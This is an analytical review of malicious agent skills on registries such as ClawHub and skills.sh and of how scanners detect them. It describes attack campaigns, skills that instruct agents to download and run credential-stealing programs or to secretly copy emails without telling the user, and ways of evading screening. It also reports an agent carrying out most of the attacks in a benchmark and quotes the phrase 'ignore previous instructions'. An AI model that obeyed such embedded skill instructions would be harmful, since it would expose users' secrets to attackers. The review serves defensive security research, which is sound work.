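The broad rules found ClawHavoc because they were broad, which also made them raise false alarms. A scanner that ran only narrow rules on 1 February would have missed ClawHavoc until someone else found it.

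### Skills that passed ClawHub's screening

Attackers soon moved the malicious code to outside websites, so the skills themselves scanned clean. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes later skills that had no encoded command in SKILL.md, only ordinary documentation and a one-line instruction to install a program from an outside website.

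ClawHub's new screening also let some malicious skills through. In June 2026 Unit 42 reported on five that had been available for download from the registry between February and May. Two were financial schemes that did not steal credentials. One steered users towards products that earned its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool their cryptocurrency to push up the price of a token. The remaining three delivered malware like that seen in ClawHavoc.

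Two of those three posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets. Both reused ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite and paste-site page almost exactly, but with a new server and a different data-stealing program. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. The cantpwn.com scan helps explain why a rule limited to the old campaign's servers and files would have missed both, while a broad rule for paste sites could have matched if its list included the site in question. The broad rule would also have flagged legitimate skills.

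The third skill, omnicogg, still used the server address known from ClawHavoc, so even a narrow rule could have matched it. But its publisher had padded a README file with 22 MB of meaningless characters, and many scanners skip files above a certain size. VirusTotal returned a clean verdict. A scanner that skips a file should report it as unexamined or refuse the skill, because otherwise the file appears to have passed. ClawHub was still offering omnicogg in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had disclosed it in March.

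Northecho, which promotes a skill scanner called WAINGRO, compared three methods on twelve ClawHub skills linked to a command server, the machine an attacker uses to control infected computers. WAINGRO flagged all twelve, ClawHub's moderation flagged nine, and VirusTotal flagged none. Moderation rated the three it missed benign with high confidence, and one of them was the most installed of the twelve, with 39 installs. WAINGRO's result means little if, as seems likely, the twelve skills were ones it had already found.

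YARA rules can match an address inside a markdown file, so Northecho goes too far in explaining VirusTotal's zero detections by saying that signatures can't detect such an address. The comparison suggests that VirusTotal's engines had no such rule or didn't apply one to markdown files.

### Clean skills that changed after publication

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a campaign on skills.sh in which the skills were harmless at first. The attacker had copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its bundled skills, under a similar name. The skills were listed by 5 July. On 11 July, after they had gained installs and a reputation, the attacker added a malicious setup document in seven places.

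The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They instructed the agent to open the setup document only when Paperclip needed installing, and that document instructed it to download and run a program. The program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, then sent what it found to the attacker. The skills' install counters had reached a combined 1.7 million by 2 August. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of unique users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft's GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting the campaign.

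The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. The packages contained the program that did the stealing, and the skills only led to it.

Zenity found dozens more malicious skills by running them in a sandbox, where a live agent follows each skill while the system records what happens. Zenity (2026) reports that more than 30% of the dangerous skills used the agent to download and run files from an attacker's server, and that one skill passed 250,000 installs before anyone noticed it. On its *AI Total* product page, Zenity claims that the tools people rely on today flagged none of what it caught. The page doesn't name those tools or give their results, and Zenity has a sandbox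 service to promote.

By Zenity's own account, from 11 July the setup document in the Paperclip copies contained a readable command that downloaded encoded code, decoded it, ran it and deleted it. A pattern rule for that combination could have matched, but only if the scanner checked the skill again after the change, opened the setup document as well as SKILL.md, and applied the rule to installation instructions, which some scanners treat more leniently. A rule that looks for places where secrets are stored would still have failed, because the list of those places was in the downloaded program.

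The cantpwn.com program would probably have missed the change because it does not collect setup documents. It also reuses files it has already downloaded, so running it again on its stored copies would only have examined the old text.

### Missed skills leave no report

Koi's first audit found 341 malicious skills, but its report doesn't show how many it missed. The audit would have found 94% of all malicious skills if it missed 22, but only half if it missed 341. The rise to 824 by 16 February doesn't settle this, because the registry had almost quadrupled by then and the additional skills could have been new uploads or ones the first audit missed.

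The reported cases are also not a representative sample. Hundreds of skills with the same download link attract attention, and once somebody has read one of them, a rule can find the rest. A single skill that asks for a password in ordinary English attracts less attention and has no copies for a rule to find. Nearly all the credential thefts that these researchers describe in detail involve a command, a script or a download, but it is impossible to tell from case reports whether attackers rarely rely on prose alone or often do so without being noticed.

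## Surveys of whole registries

Surveys of skill registries from early 2026 disagree widely about how many skills are dangerous. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected the scan results that three marketplaces displayed for their own skills. ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of skills, skills.sh's flagged 23%, and SkillsDirectory's flagged 6%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran suspicious skills from two other registries to observe their behavior, and confirmed that only 0.16% of their whole collection was malicious. Much of the gap comes from differences in what each survey counted as a hit.

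### Risky, vulnerable and malicious

Surveys count three different things, often under the same word:

- **A risky feature** is an ability that could do harm, such as reading a key or running shell commands. The honest weather skill in the earlier example has one.
- **A vulnerability** is a weakness that somebody else could exploit, usually because the author was careless. A skill that prints the user's API key in its output has one.
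- **Malice** is the author's intention to harm whoever installs the skill.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran twelve hand-written rules over ClawHub's skills in June 2026 and found signs of some privileged ability in 85% of the skills they could read. The rules match text as ordinary as a web address. Xiong and Zhang don't treat a match as evidence of a vulnerability or bad intent, but other surveys are less careful about this.

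### SkillScan and its 26.1%

*Agent Skills in the Wild*, by Liu and colleagues, collected 42,447 skills from the registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025. It excluded duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, then analysed the remaining 31,132. Some of the skills whose source had disappeared may have been malicious ones that a platform had deleted, so the sample may understate how common malicious skills are.

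Their tool, SkillScan, looks for 14 patterns in four groups:

- **Prompt injection:** orders to override other instructions, hidden instructions, instructions to send the agent's context to an outsider, and subtle manipulation of the agent's decisions.
- **Data exfiltration:** sending data to outside addresses, harvesting environment variables, searching folders for sensitive files, and leaking the conversation.
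- **Privilege escalation:** excessive permissions, commands run as administrator, and access to stored credentials.
- **Supply chain:** dependencies without a fixed version, scripts downloaded at run time, and obfuscated code.

SkillScan first runs regular expressions over SKILL.md and the scripts. A second program, LLM Guard, applies ten ready-made detectors for problems such as invisible text. Any skill that either program flags becomes a candidate, and the rules alone flagged 90% of the 12,847 candidates. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reads each candidate and gives a verdict with a confidence score. Confirming a finding requires a score of 0.6, but overturning one made by the rules requires 0.8, because the researchers preferred false alarms to misses. After this step, 8,126 skills were still flagged, or 26.1% of all those scanned.

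Data-exfiltration patterns were the most common, appearing in 13.3% of all skills, and prompt injection was the rarest, at 0.7%. The 13.3% can include skills that send data for legitimate reasons. One of the researchers' examples of "external transmission", taken from a real skill, is a monitoring script that sends alerts to an address in its own settings, which is normal for such a tool.

The severity ratings have the same weakness. About half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, such as dependencies without version numbers. High-severity patterns, which the paper describes as "strongly suggesting malicious intent", appeared in 5.2% of all skills. But severity depends on which pattern matches, and credential access always counts as high. The paper's example of credential access is a function that loads a saved login token, as many legitimate programs do. When the researchers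 reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23, or 0.07% of all the skills they had analysed.

To validate SkillScan, two researchers labelled 200 skills that had not been used to write or tune the rules, and judged 63 of them vulnerable. The regular expressions alone had 91.2% recall and 71.4% precision. Adding the language model raised precision to 86.7% and lowered recall to 82.5%, the figures mentioned earlier, so it removed many false alarms but also dismissed some real vulnerabilities. Some of the 11 vulnerable skills that SkillScan missed described malicious actions in innocuous English. Four of its eight false alarms were legitimate security tools.

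The paper also compares SkillScan with three established code checkers on 100 skills, half of them vulnerable. Bandit, which checks Python, found 58% of the vulnerable skills. Semgrep, which matches patterns in many programming languages, found 64%, and the commercial tool Snyk Code found 68%. SkillScan found 82%. It also found 78.6% of the prompt-injection patterns, while the three code checkers found none.

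These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's discussion of its limitations says that the researchers ran no such benchmark. Bandit's reported precision of 91.2% would also require it to have flagged 31.8 skills, when the count must be a whole number. The zero for prompt injection is still believable, since these tools were designed to check program code and the injected instructions were prose.

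### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, set out to confirm malice by observing behaviour. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. Static analysis raised 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the collection.
2. The researchers ran every candidate in a sandbox that contained fake keys and recorded its network traffic. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address.
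3. Two researchers read the code and logs of those 762 and confirmed a skill only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, and the registries later removed all of them.

The static step used regular expressions for scripts but added a language model, GPT-5.2, for SKILL.md. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that malicious directions in free text vary too much in style and phrasing for regular expressions alone. The published prompt has the model check for attempts to override instructions, hidden instructions, and language that pushes the agent towards unsafe actions, but not for requests for credentials. A skill with a polite, visible request for the user's "saved settings", like the one in text C, might therefore never have become a candidate, in which case nobody would have run the skill.

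Credentials were a frequent target. The researchers labelled 632 separate malicious or dangerous elements in the 157 skills, including:

- 112 cases of harvesting credentials, mainly from environment variables
- 17 cases of reading credential files
- 86 cases of sending data to an outside server

Of the 101 skills that harvested credentials, 58 also sent data to an outside destination. A rule that required both steps would have missed the other 43, even if it recognised each step perfectly.

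The researchers found 84% of the 632 elements in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts. SKILL.md can contain commands as well as prose, so these figures don't show that most of the attacks relied on prose. The most common element, with 159 cases, was downloading and running a remote script, which text rules can often recognise. But some attacks worked through plain instructions, such as an email skill that told the agent to send a hidden copy of messages to the attacker and not to mention it in conversation.

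One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills. These skills imitated different brands but shared 26 identical lines, so the percentages above largely describe one campaign. All 85 also told users that their credentials would never be transmitted. A scanner that treated this assurance as evidence of safety would have cleared more than half of the confirmed skills.

The count of 157 malicious skills depends heavily on how the researchers treated code that didn't run. They reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and concluded that 93.2% of that sample contained triggers that the 60-second sandbox run hadn't activated. An appendix calls these skills "dormant malware". If that is right, there were roughly 3,850 more malicious skills, and the true share was about 4% instead of 0.16%. There is reason to doubt this, because the sample implies only about 200 legitimate security tools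 among all the unconfirmed candidates, while the main text says that most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but failed review were benign.

### Audits with partial checks

Snyk sells security scanners, including one for skills. Its ToxicSkills audit of February 2026 used fixed rules and several language models to scan 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub. Snyk (2026) reported at least one security issue in 1,467 of them (36.8%) and at least one critical issue in 534 (13.4%). Human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. Snyk's headline gives the total as 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that number includes skills flagged only for reading outside web pages.

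*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the researchers' own paper (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), avoids that mistake. It also gives a rate of 0.7% for passwords and keys left in ClawHub skills, while the company's post gives 10.9%. The 10.9% may be a copying error, because it is identical to the rate for suspicious downloads in the same table.

The WAINGRO scanner is free and open source. In North Echo's *I Scanned 30,000 AI Agent Skills for Malware. Here's What I Found*, Christopher Lusk reports running 28 rules over 30,037 ClawHub skills. The rules produced 263,693 findings, two-thirds of them from one rule for base64 text. Lusk reviewed 589 skills in about five hours, or half a minute each. He confirmed 43 as malicious and left 401 as suspicious.

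Lusk checked every match for signs such as known attack servers, but only a sample of the matches for credential access, so his count is least informative about credential theft that looks ordinary. Even matches to rules that seem conclusive needed checking. For example, a rule for reverse shells, which give an outsider control of a machine, matched nine malicious skills and fourteen legitimate security tools.

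*ClawdPwned* judged 2,556 ClawHub skills against the LLM Top 10, a list of security risks published by the non-profit OWASP. It classes 49 as "likely malicious", a category that includes manipulating Reddit votes as well as stealing logins. It also reports that 92.4% of the malicious skills disclosed sensitive information. No whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage, so it must be based on a different total.

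Safety, another company that sells scanning, tried static rules on popular skills, in a sample of 150 ClawHub skills and 88 skills.sh repositories. Aguirre reports in *AI Agent Skills* that the rules and the company's existing malware detector flagged 67 of the 238 entries. A language model and human reviewers then checked the flagged entries and found none to be malicious.

| Survey | Skills examined | Risky features | Vulnerabilities | Malice |
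|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang | 64,324 | 85% | not counted | not counted |
| Liu and colleagues, SkillScan | 31,132 | included under vulnerabilities | 26.1% | 23 (0.07%), from a review of 87 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% became candidates | not counted separately | 157 (0.16%) confirmed |
| Snyk (sells scanners) | 3,984 | 36.8%, including vulnerabilities | not counted separately | 76 (1.9%) confirmed |
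| North Echo, WAINGRO | 30,037 | 263,693 findings | not counted | 43 (0.14%) confirmed, 401 suspicious |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | not counted | not counted | 49 (1.9%) "likely" |
| Aguirre, Safety (sells scanners) | 238 | 28% | not counted | 0 confirmed |

Safety's finding of no malicious skills is consistent with the other results. If 0.14% of skills were malicious, as in the WAINGRO scan, a random sample of 238 would contain none about seven times out of ten. Safety also chose the most popular skills, which are probably less likely than others to be malicious.

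### Why proper use of a key looks like theft

Benign skills, like the image skill in the first section, also send keys to outside addresses, which caused false alarms in the Safety trial. Early versions of the rules flagged about 30 ClawHub skills for credential exfiltration, but all of them used Maton, a legitimate service that forwards requests to products such as Gmail and Salesforce.

A Maton skill's command contains the name of a program that sends web requests, the variable that holds the user's key, and an outside address. A thief's command can contain the same three things, but it sends the key somewhere other than the service it belongs to.

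A rule could test for that if it had a list of every key and its proper destination, but Aguirre says the list would have to be enormous. Comparing the address with the skill's description wouldn't always help either, because a skill described as a Gmail helper might reasonably contact Maton and never contact Google directly.

Warnings about attacks also caused false positives. A skill called agentmail matched a rule for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" because it quoted the phrase to explain how an attacker might abuse an agent's inbox. Aguirre says that having a language model review the flagged skills brought the false-positive rate below 5%.

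Holzbauer and colleagues checked whether each flagged skill fitted the GitHub project around it, since a deployment skill that reads cloud keys makes sense inside a deployment tool. Of 2,887 flagged combinations of skill and project, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious after this check.

That result suggests that many of the alarms were false, but it doesn't prove that the other 2,872 were harmless. The attacker described in the previous section copied the whole of Paperclip, including the project that made the skills look appropriate. The method also needs a GitHub project to compare with, but ClawHub hosts its skills itself. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore offer their score as a way to decide what to review first.

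### What the flagged share measures

The share of skills that a scanner flags, *q*, depends on the malicious share *p*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*:

*q* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

When malicious skills are rare, the second term dominates and *q* is close to *f*. Suppose 1% of skills are malicious and two scanners each catch 90% of them. If one scanner flags 5% of benign skills and the other 45%, they will flag 5.9% and 45.5% of the registry. The marketplaces' figures of 6% and 46.8% could therefore come from equally dangerous collections. False-positive rates can be higher still. In a labelled test in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), YARA flagged 49 of 60 benign skills.

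In principle, researchers can estimate the true share *p* from the flagged share *q* with *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*), where *r* is the scanner's recall and *f* is its false-positive rate. Liu and colleagues did this for vulnerabilities and got 26.5%, close to their original 26.1%. Malicious skills are much rarer, which makes the estimate too sensitive to the false-positive rate to be useful. If a scanner with 80% recall flags 5% of a registry, a false-positive rate of 4.9% implies that 0.13% of skills are malicious, while a rate of 4% implies 1.3%.

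The share of skills flagged also depends on the threshold. *SkillsMetric* (2026) assigned risk scores to 138,133 SKILL.md files and flagged 1.75% of them. Flagging everything above its "safe" level would have raised the share to 17.6%. Most of the skills with the highest risk scores were legitimate security tools.

Scanners flag different skills even on the same registry. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Rivera, Appel and Paz, compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a static analyser. SkillSpector is made by NVIDIA, where all three authors work. Only 0.69% of skills were flagged by all three scanners, and no two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. Disagreement alone doesn't show whether the scanners are catching different threats or raising different false alarms.

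### The skills nobody checked

The recall of these surveys is unknown, as it was for Koi's audit, because we don't know how many unflagged skills are malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues classed the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns as likely benign. If one in 1,000 of those was malicious, the survey missed 94 malicious skills in that group, and its recall was at most 63%.

The researchers looked at some of the unflagged skills because they needed 150 benign ones for a test set. They replaced 12 after the two reviewers disagreed about them, but don't say what the disagreements were about. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged skills are malicious, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen ones without finding a malicious one. At the 15 to 30 minutes per skill that SkillScan's annotators needed, that would take 750 to 1,500 hours.

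Some published recall figures come from testing a scanner on its own discoveries. Snyk claims 90–100% recall for its critical detectors on the 76 confirmed malicious skills. But its researchers found those 76 by reviewing skills that the scanners had flagged, so the test could not include any malicious skill that the scanners missed. Snyk also reports that the critical detectors flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. It had tuned its detectors to avoid false alarms on widely used skills, so this result is little evidence of how often they raise false alarms on the rest of a registry.

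Comparing independent audits can at least show that a count is incomplete. Koi listed 341 malicious skills on ClawHub around the start of February 2026, while Snyk confirmed 76 in a larger collection from the same period, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge is an undercount. Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of early OpenClaw skills were malicious.

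Xiong and Zhang came closest to measuring recall. Two annotators labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, including 100 that all three scanners had passed. Each scanner had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the annotators thought needed review. These percentages don't show what share of skills that steal credentials the scanners would catch, because the sample came from a pool of only 276 skills and the annotators flagged any serious concern about privacy, money or similar interests.

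## Benchmark tests of detection and false alarms

Benchmarks measure recall, which registry surveys do not. In most of the results published in 2026, scanners either caught most of the malicious skills but also flagged a large share of the benign ones, or raised few false alarms but missed most of the attacks.

### YARA and Cisco's scanner on 140 held-out skills

*The Devil Wears Markdown* provides the most direct test of YARA, using a dataset of 400 malicious and 300 benign skills. It uses 560 of them to choose settings for each scanner and keeps the other 140 (80 malicious and 60 benign) for the final test. Skills with identical contents went into the same group, so exact copies could not inflate the results.

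YARA reports matches but doesn't classify a skill as safe or malicious, so the researchers had to decide how many alerts made a skill "malicious". They used the development data to set the threshold at 11 alerts for YARA, one for Cisco's Skill Scanner, and six for OSS-Detect-Backdoor, a Microsoft tool that searches open-source packages with regular expressions. They also ran Cisco's scanner with its optional LLM judge, using the small language model Qwen3 8B, and took the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe for that version.

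| Method | Malicious flagged (of 80) | Benign flagged (of 60) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YARA, general rule collections | 73 | 49 | 60% |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 60% |
| Cisco, default | 73 | 33 | 69% |
| Cisco with a small language model | 68 | 40 | 63% |
| Flagging every skill | 80 | 60 | 57% |

YARA caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 82% of the benign ones, so it did little better than a program that flags everything (last row). Flagging everything even scores slightly higher on F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, at 0.727 against YARA's 0.723. In a test this small, a gap like the one between 91% and 82% would appear by chance roughly one time in ten. Cisco's default scanner caught as many malicious skills as YARA with 16 fewer false alarms, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference between its results and those of flagging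 everything.

With the language model added, Cisco's scanner caught five fewer malicious skills and flagged seven more benign ones. Part of the drop in recall may come from a change in how the researchers counted. For the default version, they counted a skill as flagged if it raised an alert of any severity. For the version with the model, they used Cisco's own verdict, which ignores medium findings, so a malicious skill called emotion-bird passed as safe despite several of them. The extra false alarms are harder to explain this way, because the version with the model called at least seven benign skills unsafe out of the 27 on which the default scanner had raised no alert. These results are for one small model, and larger models did better in other tests.

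### Why benign skills drew more alerts

YARA's alert count was no better than chance at ranking malicious skills above benign ones. The AUC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen malicious skill has more alerts than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. On the development data, YARA scored 0.47, OSS-Detect-Backdoor 0.49 and Cisco's default scanner 0.72.

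Because the AUC is near 0.5, changing the threshold is unlikely to help much. In the final test, at least three-quarters of the benign skills and at least three-quarters of the malicious skills had 22 or more YARA alerts, twice the threshold of 11. Raising the threshold would have cleared both kinds of skill at about the same rate.

Benign skills had more alerts on average than malicious ones, 105.78 against 60.05, but the medians were almost the same, at 55 for benign skills and 54.5 for malicious ones. The difference in averages comes from a minority of benign skills with very many alerts. A quarter of the benign skills had more than 123, and one had 814, while the highest count for a malicious skill was 304.

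The paper doesn't test what caused this, but the size of the skills is a likely explanation. Suppose a set of general rules matches ordinary technical text about once every 100 lines. A legitimate cloud-administration skill with 5,000 lines of scripts and reference pages then gets about 50 alerts. A malicious skill with 300 lines gets three, plus perhaps two for the theft itself. The alert count mostly measures how much technical text a skill contains. Dividing the count by text length would remove some of this effect, and giving more weight to rules that rarely match benign skills would remove more.

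The YARA rules were also poorly suited to the task. They came from public collections on a community list and were written for general use, not for skills. The result therefore shows how an existing YARA library performs on a folder of skills. It gives little evidence of how well rules written for skills would perform, such as the narrow ClawHavoc rule described earlier.

The benign labels are another weakness. The researchers took 200 of the 300 benign skills from a curated GitHub list, VoltAgent's Awesome Agent Skills, without checking them independently for malice. The other 100 came from *MalSkillBench*, a benchmark by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), which treats popular ClawHub skills as benign if they passed the registry's screening. Some "false alarms" could therefore be real detections, but probably not many, because the surveys in the previous section confirmed malice in fewer than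 2% of skills. At that rate, about one of the 60 would be malicious.

### How many alarms would be real in a registry

More than half of the 140 test skills were malicious, a much larger share than in a registry. Cisco's default figures give a recall of 73/80, or 91%, and a false-positive rate of 33/60, or 55%. Applying these rates to a registry of 10,000 skills gives the following numbers.

| | If 1% are malicious | If 12% are malicious |
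|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 100 | 1,200 |
| Malicious skills flagged | 91 | 1,095 |
| Benign skills flagged | 5,445 | 4,840 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | 1.6% | 18% |

Koi's audit found that roughly 12% of skills on ClawHub were malicious during the ClawHavoc campaign. Even at that rate, about four of every five alarms would have been false. If 1% of skills were malicious, reviewers would have to read 5,536 flagged skills to find 91 malicious ones. SkillScan's annotators needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill, so this would take about 1,400 to 2,800 hours.

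The same result can be written in terms of odds. If *r* is the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

odds after an alarm = odds before × *r*/*f*.

Cisco's default scanner has an *r*/*f* of 1.66, so an alarm raises the odds that a skill is malicious by only two-thirds. The general YARA rules have an *r*/*f* of 1.12, so an alarm from them hardly changes the odds. A clean result from Cisco's scanner is more informative. If 1% of all skills are malicious, only about 0.2% of the skills it doesn't flag are.

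At a 1% base rate, a scanner with this recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be real. A test with 60 benign skills is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the scanner flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 5%, and then only about 16% of its alarms would be real.

### A detector that caught 93% of data theft

*SkillsMetric*, the static analyser whose registry scan appeared in the previous section, did much better on a benchmark that its own developers built. It combines more than 50 regular expressions with four other checks:

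- a statistical test for encoded or encrypted text
- an analysis of whether data flows from a secret to the network
- a search for unusual combinations of software libraries
- a comparison of what the skill claims to do with what its code does

It adds up the results into a score from 0 to 100 and flags a skill at 25.

The developers used 2,000 skills from a public collection as benign examples and made 266 malicious ones. They made 199 of these by inserting an attack into a real, harmless skill, and wrote most of the others from scratch. The results varied greatly across the 16 types of attack.

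| Attack type | Samples | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration by code | 28 | 26 | 93% |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 29 | 24 | 83% |
| Encoded command | 29 | 13 | 45% |
| Prompt injection in prose | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Script fetched from a remote site | 29 | 8 | 28% |
| Destruction of the user's files or settings | 11 | 0 | 0% |

The data-exfiltration attacks suit this analyser because they leave evidence of every step. A program reads a secret, perhaps encodes it, and sends it out, and the most heavily weighted check looks for that sequence. The developers also chose the weights after seeing how each check responded to these same attacks, so the 93% partly measures how well they fitted the detector to their own examples.

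The 42% detection rate for prompt injection overstates how well the analyser detects theft attempted through prose alone. According to the paper, the samples the analyser caught contained code blocks, which triggered the regular expressions. It appears to have caught none of the samples that had only sentences. The 42% is also very uncertain because it is based on only 12 samples, and the true rate for prompt injection could be anywhere from about 19% to 68%.

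The analyser missed every destructive skill because these skills used ordinary functions for deleting files or changing permissions. They sent nothing over the network, encoded no text, and used no unusual libraries. Legitimate clean-up scripts call the same functions, so only the choice of folder reveals the attack. A rule that flagged every deletion would catch these attacks but would also flag many legitimate scripts.

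In real registries, the 28% detection rate for remote scripts matters as much as the zero. Downloading and running a remote script was the most common malicious element in the skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and most ClawHavoc skills also relied on an outside download. A detector can score 93% on theft that happens inside the skill and still miss most skills that download the code that steals credentials.

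Across all 16 types, the analyser flagged 166 of the 266 malicious skills, a recall of 62%. Its reported precision of 63% implies about 96 false alarms among the 2,000 benign skills, or 4.8%. If 1% of the skills in a registry were malicious, about 12% of the analyser's alarms would be correct. The paper's cross-validation, which repeats the evaluation on different parts of the data, gives a precision of 89% at almost the same recall, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

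### VirusTotal's zero out of 91

Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result with VirusTotal in *AgentTrap*. Their benchmark mainly tests whether agents carry out attacks hidden in skills, but they first ran several scanners on the skills. The benchmark contains 91 malicious tasks and 50 benign ones, each pairing an ordinary request, such as editing a slide deck, with an installed skill.

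VirusTotal flagged none of the 91 malicious skills. Cisco's static rules flagged 26, and the regular expressions of Liu, Chen and colleagues flagged 31. SkillScan with its language model did best among the scanners from outside the team, flagging 50 (55%). The team's LLM judge flagged 80 of the 91 and only two of the 50 benign skills. But the judge's prompt drew on the team's analysis of plausible attacks, and the team had also designed most of the attacks in the test.

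When Zhuang and colleagues gave the skills to the language model Kimi K2.6 with a minimal set of tools, it carried out 75 of the 91 attacks that VirusTotal had passed.

They attribute VirusTotal's score of zero to the nature of the attacks, which hide a harmful step in a plausible workflow and so leave no signature to match. The test's design is probably another reason. They created 81 of the 91 malicious skills themselves by adding attacks to popular harmless ones, and for safety they replaced dangerous destinations with inactive web addresses and imitation services. VirusTotal is strongest at recognising files and addresses that somebody has already reported, and nobody had reported these new ones.

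The remaining ten malicious tasks used real ClawHub skills, and VirusTotal flagged none of those either, so newness isn't the whole explanation. But the paper describes the ten as "malicious or unsafe", so some may have been risky without containing anything an antivirus engine should detect.

The 93% in *SkillsMetric* and the 0% in *AgentTrap* come from different tools tested on different attacks, so they don't contradict each other. The 93% is for a purpose-built analyser, tested on code that its developers had written to steal data. The 0% is for a service that looks for known malware, tested on mostly new attacks that covered 16 kinds of harm and often worked through instructions. To separate the effect of the tool from that of the attacks, researchers have to run the same tool on different kinds of attack.

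### The same scanner on different attacks

Guo and colleagues did this with a much larger benchmark of 4,000 benign skills and 3,944 malicious ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 come from ClawHub, 27 come from the test suites of existing scanners, and a language model generated the other 3,214 using patterns from known malware and prompt injections.

The researchers ran every generated skill in a sandbox and kept it only if they saw evidence of the intended attack. For attacks in code, the evidence was mostly a recorded action, such as opening a file or contacting a server. For attacks in prose, a second language model checked the agent's answer and accepted the skill whether the agent obeyed the malicious instruction or noticed it and refused. Some of the "verified" prose attacks may therefore fail against a careful agent.

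VirusTotal's recall was 21.6% on the whole benchmark and 87.9% on the 703 real skills. Most of the real skills (609) delivered malware, usually through a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of the collection. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware. It caught three (9.1%) of the 33 real skills that Guo and colleagues classed as credential theft, and three of the 18 that stole other data.

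VirusTotal misses ten of every eleven credential-theft skills in this collection, so someone who saw only the 87.9% might install it as a defence it doesn't provide. Timing probably also helped it detect the malware, because the researchers found the real skills through public reports, and by then antivirus companies had had time to add the campaign's files and addresses to their lists.

VirusTotal raised four false alarms among the 4,000 benign skills, but this count may understate how often it wrongly flags skills. The researchers chose the most downloaded skills that had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so a skill it had wrongly flagged might never have entered the benign set.

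Cisco's static rules had a recall of 35.6% and raised 384 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 9.6%. They caught 46.9% of attacks in code, 72.0% of attacks in which the instructions prepared something that a script then used, and only 18.7% of attacks entirely in prose. Most of these prose attacks had aims other than theft, such as changing the agent's role or getting it to ignore safety rules, and only 42 of the 1,300 generated ones stole credentials. But the 18.7% recall is consistent with the results of *SkillsMetric*, whose analyser also had trouble when there was no code to examine.

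Other scanners had different rates of misses and false alarms. SkillScan-Security, a rule-based tool unrelated to Liu and colleagues' SkillScan, caught 84% of the malicious skills but also flagged 64% of the benign ones. Skill Security Scan, another rule-based tool, flagged 9% of the malicious skills and 21% of the benign ones, so a skill it flagged was more likely to be benign than one it didn't flag.

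Scanners with a language model did better overall, but none was close to perfect. Cisco's scanner, this time with GPT-5.4-mini, caught 93% of the malicious skills and flagged 37% of the benign ones. The scanner from the software company Sentry caught 98% and flagged 23%. On the 33 real cases of credential theft, Cisco's scanner caught 73% and Sentry's caught 82%. In a registry where 1% of skills are malicious, Sentry's false-positive rate of 23% would mean that about 4% of its alarms were real.

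### Skills from sources the detector has not seen

In a typical benchmark, the skills for development and final testing come from the same sources. A detector can then learn features of those sources that are unrelated to malice, such as a common heading or way of describing a task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *MaliciousSkillBench*. They combined 13 public collections, removed duplicates, and excluded 34 skills that some collections labelled malicious and others benign, which left 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 benign ones.

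The researchers then trained simple text detectors on part of the collection. The strongest one learns a weight for each word from labelled examples and adds up the weights of the words in a new SKILL.md. It resembles a long list of patterns chosen by a program rather than a person.

When the researchers split the skills at random into training and test sets, this detector caught 96.5% of the malicious test skills and flagged 9.4% of the benign ones. They then kept similar malicious skills in the same set, so that the detector could not be trained on one variant and tested on another. The results changed little, with 94.6% of malicious skills caught and 8.7% of benign ones flagged.

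Finally, they held back three whole sources from training. The detector still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but its false-positive rate rose to 62.4%, or 340 of 545 benign skills. It had learned to recognise the benign skills in its training data and classified unfamiliar ones as malicious. About 97% of the remaining benign skills came from a single collection, SkillTrustBench, so the detector was trained on very little variety.

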